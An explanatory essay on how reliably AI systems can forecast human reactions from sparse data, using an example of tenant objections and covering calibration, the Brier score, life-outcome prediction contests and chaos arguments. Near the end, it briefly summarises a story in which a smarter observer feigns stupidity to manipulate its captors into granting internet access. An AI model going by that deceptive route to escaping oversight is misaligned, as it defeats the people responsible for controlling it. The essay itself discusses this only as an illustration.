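# Can an AI system with limited data reliably forecast how people will react?

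## What a forecast of a human reaction is, and what makes it reliable

A forecast of a human reaction is a probability, or a range with a probability, for what a person or group will do or say after a stated event. An example is "There is an 80% chance that between 10 and 45 tenants will object within two weeks." "The tenants will be fine with it" is too vague to qualify, because almost no outcome could count against it. Pollsters, advertisers and negotiators have long made such forecasts, often only in their heads, and AI systems now make them too. Researchers use large language models, which learn from large amounts of text, to stand in for survey respondents and experimental subjects. Companies use agents built on the same models to write to customers, patients and tenants. An agent that sends a message relies on some expectation of the reply, even if nobody wrote it down.

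Suppose an AI agent manages notices for a building of 200 tenants. It has seen 12 replies to earlier notices, 11 of them accepting. The landlord now wants to ban bicycles from the stairwell, and the agent must forecast how many tenants will object.

### Four things one might forecast

"How will the tenants react?" can mean at least four things:

- One person's response. Will the tenant in flat 4B object?
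- The spread of responses in a group. How many of the 200 will object, and how much do they differ from one another?
- The change an intervention causes, which researchers call a treatment effect. How many fewer will object if the notice explains the reason for the ban?
- The response of people who know about the forecast. What happens once the tenants hear that the landlord's software expects them to go along?

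Forecasts can be right about most individuals and still be wrong about the group. If each of a building's 200 tenants has a 10% chance of objecting, the best single guess for each is "accepts", and about 90% of those guesses will be right. But adding them up gives a forecast of zero objections for the building, when the expected number is 20.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, found the same split in survey data. They gave language models additional facts about each respondent in steps, and measured how many individual answers the model got right and how far the simulated distribution of answers was from the real one. In 26% of the steps, one measure improved while the other got worse. On a question about immigration, extra facts made one model better at predicting individual answers but raised its share of "quite good"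 answers from 35% to 44%, when only 31% of real respondents had chosen that option.

A simulation can also get the average roughly right but the individuals wrong. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had language models replay a large experiment in which people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours in a network. From nine models, they picked the one whose average came closest to the human average. It reproduced the way cooperation fell early and then levelled off, but its simulated players varied much less than the human ones. On a regular grid of players, cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 0.07 in the simulation and 0.17 among people.

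Two fairly accurate forecasts can still give a badly wrong treatment effect, because the effect is the difference between them. If 30 tenants would object to a bare notice and 24 to one that gives reasons, a forecaster who expects 28 both times is off by only two and four, but predicts no effect when the real one is six fewer objections. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured both kinds of error on the same simulated people, modelled on 59,508 participants in a climate-psychology experiment across 62 countries. Three language models' errors in predicting people's answers were 1.07 times as large as those of ordinary regression, while their errors on the effects of the interventions were 2.10 times as large. Across countries, the rank correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10. The models were small and are now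 old (GPT-4o-mini was one), so the size of these errors can't be assumed to hold for current systems. The mismatch between accuracy on answers and accuracy on effects is harder to dismiss, since Li and Ji found it again in two further cross-national experiments.

Most test data do not show how people react when they know their reaction has been forecast. Someone who answered a survey years ago, for example, did not know that a model would later predict the answer.

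Even a model built for several of these kinds of forecast needs a separate score for each. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained on questionnaires, personal writing and published experiments. Its mean accuracy in predicting individuals' withheld answers was 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models. In experiments kept out of its training, it predicted the direction of the effect correctly 90.5% of the time. Someone who saw only the 90.5% figure would badly overestimate how well Chiron predicts an individual's answers.

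### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often things happen, so about 80% of the things a forecaster gives an 80% chance do happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. A forecaster can have one without the other. For example, a forecaster who knows that 8% of tenants usually object could write 8% next to every name. Those forecasts would be well calibrated as long as the usual rate holds, but they wouldn't distinguish one tenant from another. If the forecaster instead wrote 60% next to every future objector and 55% next to everyone else, the forecasts would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated.

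The Brier score, which the meteorologist Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for rain forecasts, responds to both. Code each outcome *y* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability *p*, square the difference, and average over all *n* forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

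Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, certainty about the wrong outcome scores 1, and a forecaster who writes 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's own version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice the modern ones.)

Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, both predict that the same five of ten tenants will probably object and the other five will probably accept. Ada gives each of her predictions a 70% chance of being right, while Ben gives each of his 95%. Four of the five expected objectors object and three of the five expected accepters accept, so both forecasters are right about seven of the ten tenants.

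- Ada: (7 × 0.30² + 3 × 0.70²) / 10 = 0.21
- Ben: (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) / 10 = 0.2725

The two forecasters have identical discrimination. For a randomly chosen objector and accepter, each forecaster has a 71% chance of having ranked the pair correctly, counting ties as half. But Ben would have scored better if he had forecast 50% for everyone.

The difference between the two scores, 0.0625, is the square of 0.25, the amount by which Ben overstated his confidence. More generally, if an event happens with frequency *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the average score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Only the last term depends on *p*, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so a forecaster who wants a good score should state what he or she believes. Brier commented that a forecaster who writes down unjustified certainties is "fooling nobody but himself". Statisticians call a score that rewards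 forecasters for stating what they believe a proper scoring rule.

Current language models can have the same problem as Ben. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested how well models assign probabilities to outcomes after seeing scientific evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 discriminated better than chance but had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of 50%, mainly because they were poorly calibrated. Some models gave probabilities that were systematically too low, the opposite of Ben's error. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards corrected much of the miscalibration but, by construction, did not improve discrimination. A miscalibrated forecaster can be corrected fairly easily with a long record of forecasts and outcomes, but the building has no such record, and an agent can't learn which tenants own bicycles by rescaling its forecasts.

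A model can give consistent forecasts that have neither property. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) tested how well GPT-4.1, an older model, could estimate the probability that a learner would get the next step of a problem right. Repeated runs agreed well, with correlations of about 0.77, but the estimates were too high by 33 percentage points on average, and by 47 when the model got more context. They also had almost no relation to which learners succeeded.

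Weather forecasters use "reliability" to mean calibration. A wider sense is more useful for human reactions. A method is reliable for a given target and kind of case if its probabilities have matched how often the outcomes occurred in cases of that kind, and if it discriminates well enough to help with the decision at hand.

### Surprise, bad luck and overconfidence

A surprise is an outcome to which the forecaster gave a low probability. The usual measure is Shannon surprise, the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln *p*. Ada gave a tenant a 30% chance of objecting, and Ben gave the same tenant 5%. When the tenant objects, Ada's surprise is 1.2 and Ben's is 3.0. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) compares this measure with Bayesian surprise, which is how far the forecaster's beliefs move afterwards. The two measures can differ. When a coin known to be fair lands heads,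 the outcome has some Shannon surprise, but the forecaster's beliefs about the coin don't change.

A single surprise does not show that the forecaster did anything wrong, because things with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. Bad luck is a reasonable explanation for one miss by Ben, but a weak explanation for three misses in ten. If his 95% had been right, he would miss three or more times in only about one of every ninety sets of ten forecasts. Ada also missed three, but her 70% implied exactly that many misses.

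That sum assumes the tenants' replies are independent, but neighbours talk to each other. One angry conversation on the stairs could cause all three misses, in which case the ten replies provide less evidence about Ben than ten independent replies would.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Ada's probabilities were sound, but her score of 0.21 was still well short of perfect. Part of that gap may come from irreducible uncertainty, which is the spread in outcomes that remains given everything the forecaster could observe. Model uncertainty, by contrast, is uncertainty about which description of the people is right, and more data could reduce it.

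Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) make a closely related distinction in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*. People who look identical in the forecaster's records will not all do the same thing, and no algorithm that works from the records alone can tell them apart. This variation within the group is irreducible error. Learning error is the gap between the forecast and the group's true average, which better methods or more cases can shrink. (These are the two terms in the formula for the average Brier score.) One of the people they interviewed, Charles, was a pupil whose grade average was 1.75, when an algorithm had predicted 3.15. That term he was taking online classes in the basement, where he often played video games. The algorithm's data on him stopped at age nine, and the grades were from age fifteen.

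Uncertainty is irreducible only relative to the information available, as *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues. Two tenants with the same lease and the same friendly reply to the last notice may react differently to a new one because one of them has just bought a bicycle. This difference is noise to an agent that has only the replies, but an agent that also has a list of bicycle owners can learn from it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) treats neither aleatoric (irreducible) nor epistemic (reducible) uncertainty as an absolute notion.

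Collecting more data does not always reduce a forecaster's model uncertainty, as *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves. To apply this to the building, suppose the tenants are either the sort who resent new rules or the sort who do not, and both sorts answer repair notices in the same way. If the 12 replies are all about repairs, they contain no information about which sort lives here, and neither would 12,000. A single reply about a rule would be more informative than all of them. In Young's idealised version, the forecaster's uncertainty stays at one bit, equivalent to a fair coin flip, however much data of the wrong kind arrives, and one observation of the right kind removes it entirely. Real repair replies presumably contain a little information about how tenants take to rules, but it is hard to know how much from the replies themselves.

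### Vast text, sparse data

Language models are trained on more text about tenants than any landlord will read, including lease disputes, advice columns, surveys and complaints. The agent can still have sparse data, meaning few observations of the people, situation and outcome it must forecast. General text can support a sensible first guess about how tenants tend to react to a new rule, but it doesn't include the facts of a particular building, such as who lives in 4B, whether the landlord broke a promise last winter, or that the tenants are already annoyed because the lift failed on Monday.

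We can measure how much a model's general training text helps it predict. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) defines a model's equivalent sample size as the smallest number of real observations that an ordinary statistical model would need to predict at least as well. This number applies only to one prediction problem and one choice of statistical model. It can be tiny if the language model is poorly suited to the task, and infinite if the statistical model is too rigid to ever match it. So we cannot infer from the size of the training text how much an agent knows about a bicycle ban in this building, since the same text might be as useful as hundreds of replies on one question and only three on another.

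Some researchers are much more pessimistic. Stafford, in *Predicting human behaviour*, reports a talk by Dokyun Lee, who argues that a model's ability to recall observed cases, or fill in between them, is no evidence that it can extrapolate beyond them. Stafford adds that the models will be useless to the extent that a situation is truly new. That seems too strong in the tenants' case. People have long argued about bicycles in stairwells, and the ban is new only to this building, so some of the general record should apply, though we can't tell how much from the twelve replies.

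### Trust belongs to a decision

Trusting a forecast means relying on it for a given decision. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished a forecast's quality, how well it matches what happened, from its value, how much it benefits people who use it to make decisions. A forecast can be high in one and low in the other. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather-forecasting specialists, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. The group also describes a model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots, which scores poorly by most measures but may be very useful to someone writing the public forecast.

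Suppose the agent forecasts an 80% chance of between 10 and 45 objections, and its past 80% ranges have been right about 80% of the time. Whether that is reliable enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the landlord wants to know how many hours to set aside for answering letters, the range is good enough, because a miss only means a long afternoon for somebody. But suppose the lease gives tenants a binding vote once 40 of them object, and the landlord would like to skip the residents' meeting because a vote looks unlikely. The landlord should still hold the meeting, because 40 is inside the range and the landlord could lose the rule if the forecast is wrong.

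## How much of human behaviour could be predicted with unlimited data or intelligence

The landlord had to hold the residents' meeting because the agent's range, 10 to 45 objections, was too wide to rule out a vote. A better forecaster might narrow it by having more information about the tenants or by making better use of the information it already has. Lundberg and colleagues use "learning error" for the error that a better method can reduce, and "irreducible error" for the error that only new kinds of information about people can reduce. Nobody has measured how much either could be reduced. A forecasting contest can show only that the limit on accuracy is at least as high as the best entry's score. Still, one large contest, one experiment with music and an argument from physics give some idea of where the limits come from.

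### What 160 teams could predict about 4,242 families

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the parents at the birth and when the child was one, three, five and nine. They had also questioned teachers, tested the children and visited their homes. This produced 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

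After the data from age fifteen had been collected, but before any outside researcher had seen them, the organisers invited teams to predict six outcomes: the child's school grades, the child's grit (roughly, perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the family was evicted, whether the main caregiver lost a job, and whether the main caregiver took job training. The organisers gave teams the outcomes for half of the families to learn from and kept the rest for scoring. In the end, 160 teams made valid submissions.

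The score was R², which compares a forecaster's squared errors with those of someone who writes down the average for everybody:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here *y* is the outcome, *ŷ* is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average in the training data. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. For yes-or-no outcomes such as eviction, R² is the fraction by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on the score from always giving the average rate, *ȳ*, as the probability.

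The best submissions had an R² of about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² is based on squared errors, even 0.2 reflects only a small reduction in the typical error. The winning R² for grades was 0.19, which means the typical error was only 10% smaller than if the team had predicted the same grade for every child.

The organisers also ran a simple regression with four predictors that an expert had picked. Three described the mother at the time of the birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or a similar measure, when the child was nine. This model did only slightly worse than the winners and beat many of the other submissions.

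The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best one was to the truth. All the teams made large errors on the same few children, usually because those children's outcomes were far from the average. So one team's incompetence can't explain the low scores. But all the teams learned from the same 2,121 families, and people with other data might not face the same limit. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists the explanations that researchers have offered: theories of child development are incomplete or wrong, the outcomes are inherently unpredictable, or the sample was too small for machine learning. We can't determine which is right from the Challenge alone.

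Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) checked whether the organisers had happened to pick six hard outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, they predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, such as the child's height (0.62) and whether the caregiver was married to the child's other parent (0.63). But a regression on the child's sex and height at nine relative to others predicted height just as well. Across all the outcomes, the median gain over a regression with a single predictor was 0.01.

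*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a similar illusion in forecasts of scientists' careers. Models appeared to predict a researcher's future h-index (a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has) very well, but mainly because the index is cumulative, so last year's value makes up most of next year's.

Predictions can be well calibrated and still have a low R². The teams' predictions lacked discrimination, meaning they did little to distinguish people who would have different outcomes. Newer methods might do somewhat better, and Cantrell and colleagues leave open how models pretrained on many other tables of data would perform.

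### Why the forecasts of grades went wrong

To find out what the data had missed, Lundberg and colleagues went back to 40 of the families and carried out 114 interviews with 73 people. They chose many children whose grades were far above or below the winning algorithm's prediction, and some whose grades it had predicted well. The main interviewer didn't know the child's grade or the prediction.

Some of the causes had not happened yet when the researchers collected the predictors. For example, Charles did badly in the term when he took his online classes in the basement. Bella's parents were married and had steady jobs, and her mother remembered Bella's childhood as ordinary and happy. Her father died after the last round of data that the teams could use. By fifteen she was getting into fights and struggling in class, and she later dropped out of school.

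Other causes already existed, but nobody had asked about them. Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, so an elderly neighbour looked after Lola before school, and her grandparents lent their address to get her into a better school. The algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, but she got 3.75.

In Hennessey's case, the survey included the right question but recorded the answer too coarsely. At nine, she said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. Many children presumably chose that option for milder reasons, but Hennessey's mother fought with her physically and sometimes threw her out of the house. The algorithm predicted 2.71, and her average was 1.25.

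The interviewers found no short list of extra questions that would have fixed the forecasts, because the missing fact was different for each child. Collecting more data is therefore not a simple remedy. Data on more families reduce learning error but not irreducible error. More facts about each family reduce irreducible error, but they also multiply the ways in which families can differ, which leaves fewer similar families to learn from. Even if an expert kept only 1,000 of the variables and let only pairs of them interact, the model would have 500,500 quantities to estimate from about two thousand children.

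Interviews like these are good evidence that the records lacked important facts, but weaker evidence that a forecaster who had those facts would have predicted the grades correctly. Anyone who knows that a girl failed eighth grade can find a reason for it in her childhood, and there were presumably other children whose fathers died but whose grades didn't fall.

Greater intelligence would help with one part of this. Imagine an AI system that had learned enough about childhood from other sources to know the true average grade of children with any given record. It would have no learning error and would beat all 160 teams by some unknown margin. But it still wouldn't know that Bella's father was going to die, and could at best allow for the chance that something like that would happen to her.

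All of these forecasts looked six years ahead, while the agent in the building is looking only two weeks ahead. Lundberg and colleagues expect their pessimism not to apply to very short horizons, or to outcomes that closely follow their own past values. An event such as a bereavement is much less likely to happen within two weeks than within six years. So an R² of 0.2 is a poor guide to how well anyone could predict the tenants' replies, although unasked questions and coarse records can make a forecast less accurate over any horizon.

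### When people copy one another

A short horizon helps less when people react to each other. Salganik, one of the Challenge's organisers, had shown this earlier with Dodds and Watts in an experiment known as Music Lab, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They set up a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero.

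Different songs became popular in the eight worlds, even though the worlds had the same songs and the same kind of visitors. Chance differences in who visited could not fully explain this. When the researchers repeatedly split the visitors who saw no counts into random halves, the songs' market shares differed less between the halves than between the worlds. In a second experiment, they listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the counts harder to ignore, and the differences between worlds grew. The songs that visitors liked best when choosing alone never did very badly, and those they liked least never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

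Salganik, Dodds and Watts conclude that knowing more about the songs or the visitors could not remove this unpredictability. That is right for a forecast made before the site opens, unless the forecaster somehow knows who will arrive in which order and what each will click. A forecaster who could watch the first few hundred downloads would presumably do much better, because later visitors also saw the download counts. In all eight worlds, the gap between hits and flops was wider than among visitors who chose alone, so a forecaster could also have predicted a bigger hit without knowing which song it would be.

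The tenants are more like the visitors who saw the counts. If the first person to answer in the residents' group chat is furious about the bicycle ban, others who wouldn't have minded much may join in. This influence could well be stronger than in Music Lab, where visitors saw only a number and couldn't talk to one another.

### Retest consistency as a rough ceiling

People may also answer the same question differently two weeks later, even when nothing important has changed. Retest consistency is how often people repeat their own earlier answer or choice. Researchers who test AI systems on particular individuals often treat it as a ceiling and report a model's accuracy as a share of it, because they don't expect a model to predict a person's answer better than that person's own earlier answer does.

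A model can predict a person's response more accurately than that person's own earlier response does. Suppose Maria accepts 80% of her landlord's notices, and whether she accepts a given one depends only on her mood that morning. Two of her responses will match if she accepts both times (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or objects both times (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so her retest consistency is 68%. A forecaster who predicts "accepts" every time is right 80% of the time. Maria's last response is a worse guide because it reflects her mood on one morning. A forecaster who has seen many of her responses, or many from people like her, can average out the moods.

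If a person says yes to a yes-or-no choice with probability *p* each time, independently of earlier answers, they give the same answer twice with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². A forecaster who always guesses their more likely answer is right with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger, and this is never below the retest consistency. For answers on a numerical scale, if the noise is independent each time and the correlation between two rounds of answers is *r*, a forecaster who knew everybody's true average could reach a correlation of √*r* with a single round. For example, a retest correlation of 0.64 would allow a forecast correlation of 0.8.

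Retest consistency can also overstate how steady people are, because some remember their first answers and repeat them.

If noise in single answers were the main problem, forecasts should improve a great deal when researchers combine several answers into one measure. Cantrell and colleagues could check this because some of their outcomes were scales, such as material hardship, which averages 11 questions about problems such as hunger, eviction and unpaid bills. The median R² was 0.06 for scales and 0.02 for the other outcomes. Averaging helped, but forecasts of the scales were still very poor, so momentary noise is probably not the main reason the families were hard to predict.

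### The argument from chaos

Someone might think that all these limits are temporary, and that a sufficiently intelligent system with sufficiently good sensors could predict people in as much detail as it liked. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that physics rules this out. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. In a chaotic system, small errors about the present grow exponentially into large errors about the future.
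2. Every measurement has finite precision, and quantum mechanics prevents anyone from knowing a particle's exact position and velocity together.
3. Brains and societies contain chaotic processes.
4. At least sometimes, the growing error gets all the way up to what people do, with no steadier process in between to average it out.

It follows that some predictions about people will fail for any intelligence whatsoever.

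Weather is a familiar example of the first premise. Forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days the simulations are less accurate than the historical average for the place and season. AI Impacts, the research group that published the essay, analyses a simpler case, in which a pinball bounces between three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and separated by gaps *L* of 5 cm. The board has no slope or friction, which makes the game easier to predict than a real one.

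Suppose we are wrong by a tiny distance about where the ball will strike a disk. Because the disk is round, the surface there is tilted differently from what we thought, by an angle of at least the error divided by *R*. Reflection doubles that angle. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the doubled angle has turned into a new error of at least 2*L*/*R* times the old one, and 2 × 5 / 2 = 5. So the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce:

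$$\text{error after } N \text{ bounces} \;\geq\; 5^{N} \times \text{initial error}$$

If each bounce off a disk multiplies the error in a ball's position by five, an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, after 12 bounces. The error is then 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so we no longer know whether the ball will hit the next one. Better measurement helps very little. If we can locate the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, we lose track of it after three or four bounces. Locating it a million times more precisely, to within an atom's width, adds fewer than nine bounces.

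The first two premises are solid. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence for the third at several scales. Single neurons can behave chaotically in conditions close to those in a living animal. The retina can too. Its cells respond the same way to every flash of a slowly flashing light, but above 9 flashes a second every other response differs, and above 15 the responses become chaotic. The evidence for the whole brain is mixed. Recordings during epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, but researchers disagree about whether normal ones are. At the scale of societies, traffic can flow chaotically.

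One of these findings is that the smell centre in a rabbit's brain is chaotic most of the time but settles into a regular rhythm when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned. If larger parts of the human brain work at all like this, which is a guess, a clear and familiar stimulus could even make people easier to predict for a while.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Heninger and Johnson ask whether some less chaotic level of the brain breaks the link between atoms and behaviour, and they describe such questions as at least partly unsolved. AI Impacts also concedes that the strong version of the claim, that human behaviour is unpredictable in general, is plainly false, since we can predict some of it long in advance. For example, most of the tenants will sleep at home tonight and pay the rent next month. The weaker claim, that some details of what people do can't be predicted, still stands,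 but the argument doesn't establish whether a reply to a notice about bicycles is one of those details.

### Averages, steering and human planning

One reply to the argument is that averages are often predictable even when details aren't. We know the usual rainfall for July, for example, though we can't forecast whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next July. Heninger and Johnson accept this for simple chaotic systems, but add that in more complicated ones the averages themselves can shift unpredictably or settle into different patterns depending on the system's starting conditions.

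Suppose chaos makes each tenant's response in the building random, with an independent 10% chance of an objection. The number of objections would still have an 80% chance of falling between 15 and 25. Forty would be almost impossible, so the landlord could safely skip the meeting. The agent's actual range went up to 45, which individual randomness can't explain. The extra uncertainty must come from not knowing the true rate, or from the chance that the tenants will influence one another. The agent could learn more about the rate, but influence is harder to account for, since a song's market share in Music Lab was also a group total, yet it was unpredictable.

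Another reply is that a skilled agent can steer events, so it doesn't need to predict everything. AI Impacts makes this point about its own example, pinball. Professional players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that reliably returns it, so it spends little time in the chaotic part of the board and they don't calculate a long series of bounces. A landlord can do something similar by putting in a bicycle rack before announcing the ban, or by sending the notice to one staircase first and rewording it if people are upset.

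But steering depends on feedback, and on corrections that arrive before the errors have grown too large. An agent that sends one message to all 200 tenants and can't take it back has no chance to correct it. Steering also requires some forecasts. The pinball player knows what the ramp will do, and the landlord needs some idea of what effect a bicycle rack will have.

Critics also object that if chaos meant advanced AI could never plan effectively, it would rule out human planning too. People deal with the same chaotic systems, with worse instruments, and still run airlines and win elections. Arguing that a superintelligence couldn't plan much better than humans because some things are unpredictable assumes that humans have already found nearly all the predictable structure there is, and chaos theory doesn't support that assumption.

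Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that prediction has real limits, but that nothing implies humans are near them. His best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament on world events, in which the top performers, called "superforecasters", were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. The average forecaster was therefore clearly not at the limit of what can be predicted. At least some of the superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on the tournament, so Sotala doubts that they were weighing vastly more factors than everyone else.

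Sotala also reproduces the psychologist Shanteau's list of professions whose experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges perform well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers, court judges and personnel selectors perform badly. The professions that perform badly mostly involve judging other people. Shanteau attributes the difference to feedback. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right, while a parole officer often doesn't. If he is right, a system that gets better feedback could judge people much better than humans do. But people may also just be harder to predict than livestock, and the list isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

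### How much could a little data reveal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, makes the most ambitious claim on the optimistic side in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In it, the average person on Earth is as clever as our brightest students. One day the stars begin to flicker, one per second, in a pattern of bright and dim. The flickering stops after a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte, which is less than a typical phone photo. Over ten years, people work out that the pattern is a picture, probably of objects in a space with five dimensions. They test their theories by showing only the first 32 rows to students who have never seen the data and checking how well the students' models predict the other 224. When a second picture arrives, it fits the leading theory.

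Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence that watched a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that there is a theoretical limit, but he argues that it is very far above anything humans do. A yes-or-no observation can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and data uncorrelated with a quantity carry no information about it.

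In the building, if the agent records only whether each tenant accepted or objected, its 12 replies contain at most 12 bits of information, and only about five if objections are as rare as one in twelve. Specifying which of 200 tenants will object takes about 94 bits if each independently has a 10% chance of objecting. However intelligent the agent is, it would have to get the rest from elsewhere, such as the wording of the replies, the tenancy records or general knowledge about tenants.

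The two sides hardly disagree about the mathematics. Yudkowsky grants that irrelevant data are useless, and Heninger and Johnson grant that a superintelligence might find patterns that humans have missed. The difference between their favourite examples matters more. Yudkowsky's apple example is about discovering a law, and a few frames might be enough because every apple obeys the same law. In Heninger and Johnson's pinball example, we know the laws completely but still can't predict the ball's path because we don't know exactly where the ball is.

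Their real dispute is whether people are more like the apple or the pinball. Later in the story, the humans work out the psychology of the beings who sent the message, pretend to be stupid, and persuade them to grant internet access. The plot works only if the aliens' reactions follow mainly from general facts about their minds, which a clever observer could infer from very little data. Some human reactions may be like this. For example, it is easy to predict that a ban on something people use every day will annoy them. But the families in the Challenge suggest that much else depends on details, such as Lola's neighbour, that can't be inferred from general knowledge and aren't in the records.

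When a forecast lacks specific facts, asking a well-chosen question can help more than a great deal of data or intelligence. Cantrell and colleagues cite a comparison by Sivak and colleagues (2026) in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a much larger set of official records, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. Similarly, the landlord's agent could ask the tenants which of them keep bicycles on the stairs.

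## What few observations can and cannot establish

Asking every tenant about bicycles takes time, so the agent may have to forecast from the 12 replies it already has to earlier notices, one of which was an objection. Depending on how it uses those replies, it can tell the landlord that a vote on the ban is almost impossible or that there is a one in four chance of one.

### One objection in twelve

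The simplest method treats 1 in 12 as the true rate of objection. The expected number of objectors is then 200 × 1/12, or about 17. If each tenant objects independently with that probability, the standard deviation is √(200 × 1/12 × 11/12), or about 4. An 80% range is roughly 12 to 22, and the chance of reaching the 40 objections that trigger a vote is about one in five million.

This forecast is badly overconfident, because 12 replies are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A set of 12 replies would contain exactly one objection 38% of the time if the true rate were 1 in 12, and 21% of the time if it were 20%. The observed result is therefore less than twice as likely at the lower rate, and at a rate of 20% the landlord should expect 40 objections.

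A better method considers every possible rate and weights each by how well it fits the replies. This requires a prior, meaning a belief about the rate before seeing any replies. Suppose the agent starts with a uniform prior, which makes all rates from 0 to 100% equally likely. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Each rate *q* gets a weight proportional to *q*(1 − *q*)¹¹, the probability of one objection and 11 acceptances at that rate.
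2. The weighted average of the rates is 2/14, or 14.3%, which gives about 29 objectors among 200. This is the answer the agent would get by adding two imaginary replies to the real ones, one objecting and one accepting.
3. The spread has two parts. One is chance in what individual tenants do at a given rate, and the other is uncertainty about the rate itself:

$$\text{Var}(\text{objections}) = 200\,E[q(1-q)] + 200^2\,\text{Var}(q) \approx 22.9 + 326.5 = 349.4$$

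The standard deviation is the square root of this, or about 19. Uncertainty about the rate makes up 93% of the variance, and the first method leaves it out.

The 80% range is now 8 to 54, and the chance of 40 or more objections is about 25%. If this second forecast is right, the first forecaster's range of 12 to 22 has a 26% chance of containing the actual number.

The two methods' results get closer as replies accumulate. With 10 objections in 120 replies, the second method would give about 18 objectors with a standard deviation of 6.6, not far from the first method's 17 with a standard deviation of 4.

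### Other starting beliefs

Under the uniform prior, a building where 90% of tenants object is as likely as one where 10% do, which few landlords would believe. Someone who knows about tenants could start with a different belief, again expressed as imaginary replies. For example, if they believe that about 30% object, as firmly as if they had learned it from 10 earlier replies, they would add three imaginary objections and seven imaginary acceptances to the real replies.

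| Starting belief about the rate | Expected objections | Standard deviation | Chance of 40 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 in 12, with no uncertainty | 17 | 4 | 1 in 5 million |
| All rates equally likely | 29 | 19 | 25% |
| About 5%, worth 40 replies | 12 | 7 | 0.3% |
| About 18%, worth 11 replies | 26 | 15 | 17% |
| About 30%, worth 10 replies | 36 | 17 | 38% |

The agent's range of 10 to 45 is what someone with the 18% belief would give. The last three beliefs all seem defensible, because most notices draw few complaints but a ban on something people use could draw many. Twelve replies can't settle which belief is right, and the chance of a vote varies from 0.3% to 38% between them. An agent that reports a single range should therefore also tell the landlord which starting belief it used.

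### Who writes back

All of these calculations depend on the 12 replies being like a random sample of what the tenants think. But the tenants chose whether to write, and people who write to their landlord may well differ from people who don't.

If annoyed tenants are three times as likely to reply as contented ones, one objection in 12 replies suggests about 6 objectors in the building. If they are a third as likely to reply, perhaps because they have given up on the landlord or worry about their lease, the same replies suggest about 43. The replies alone are not enough to determine which is true.

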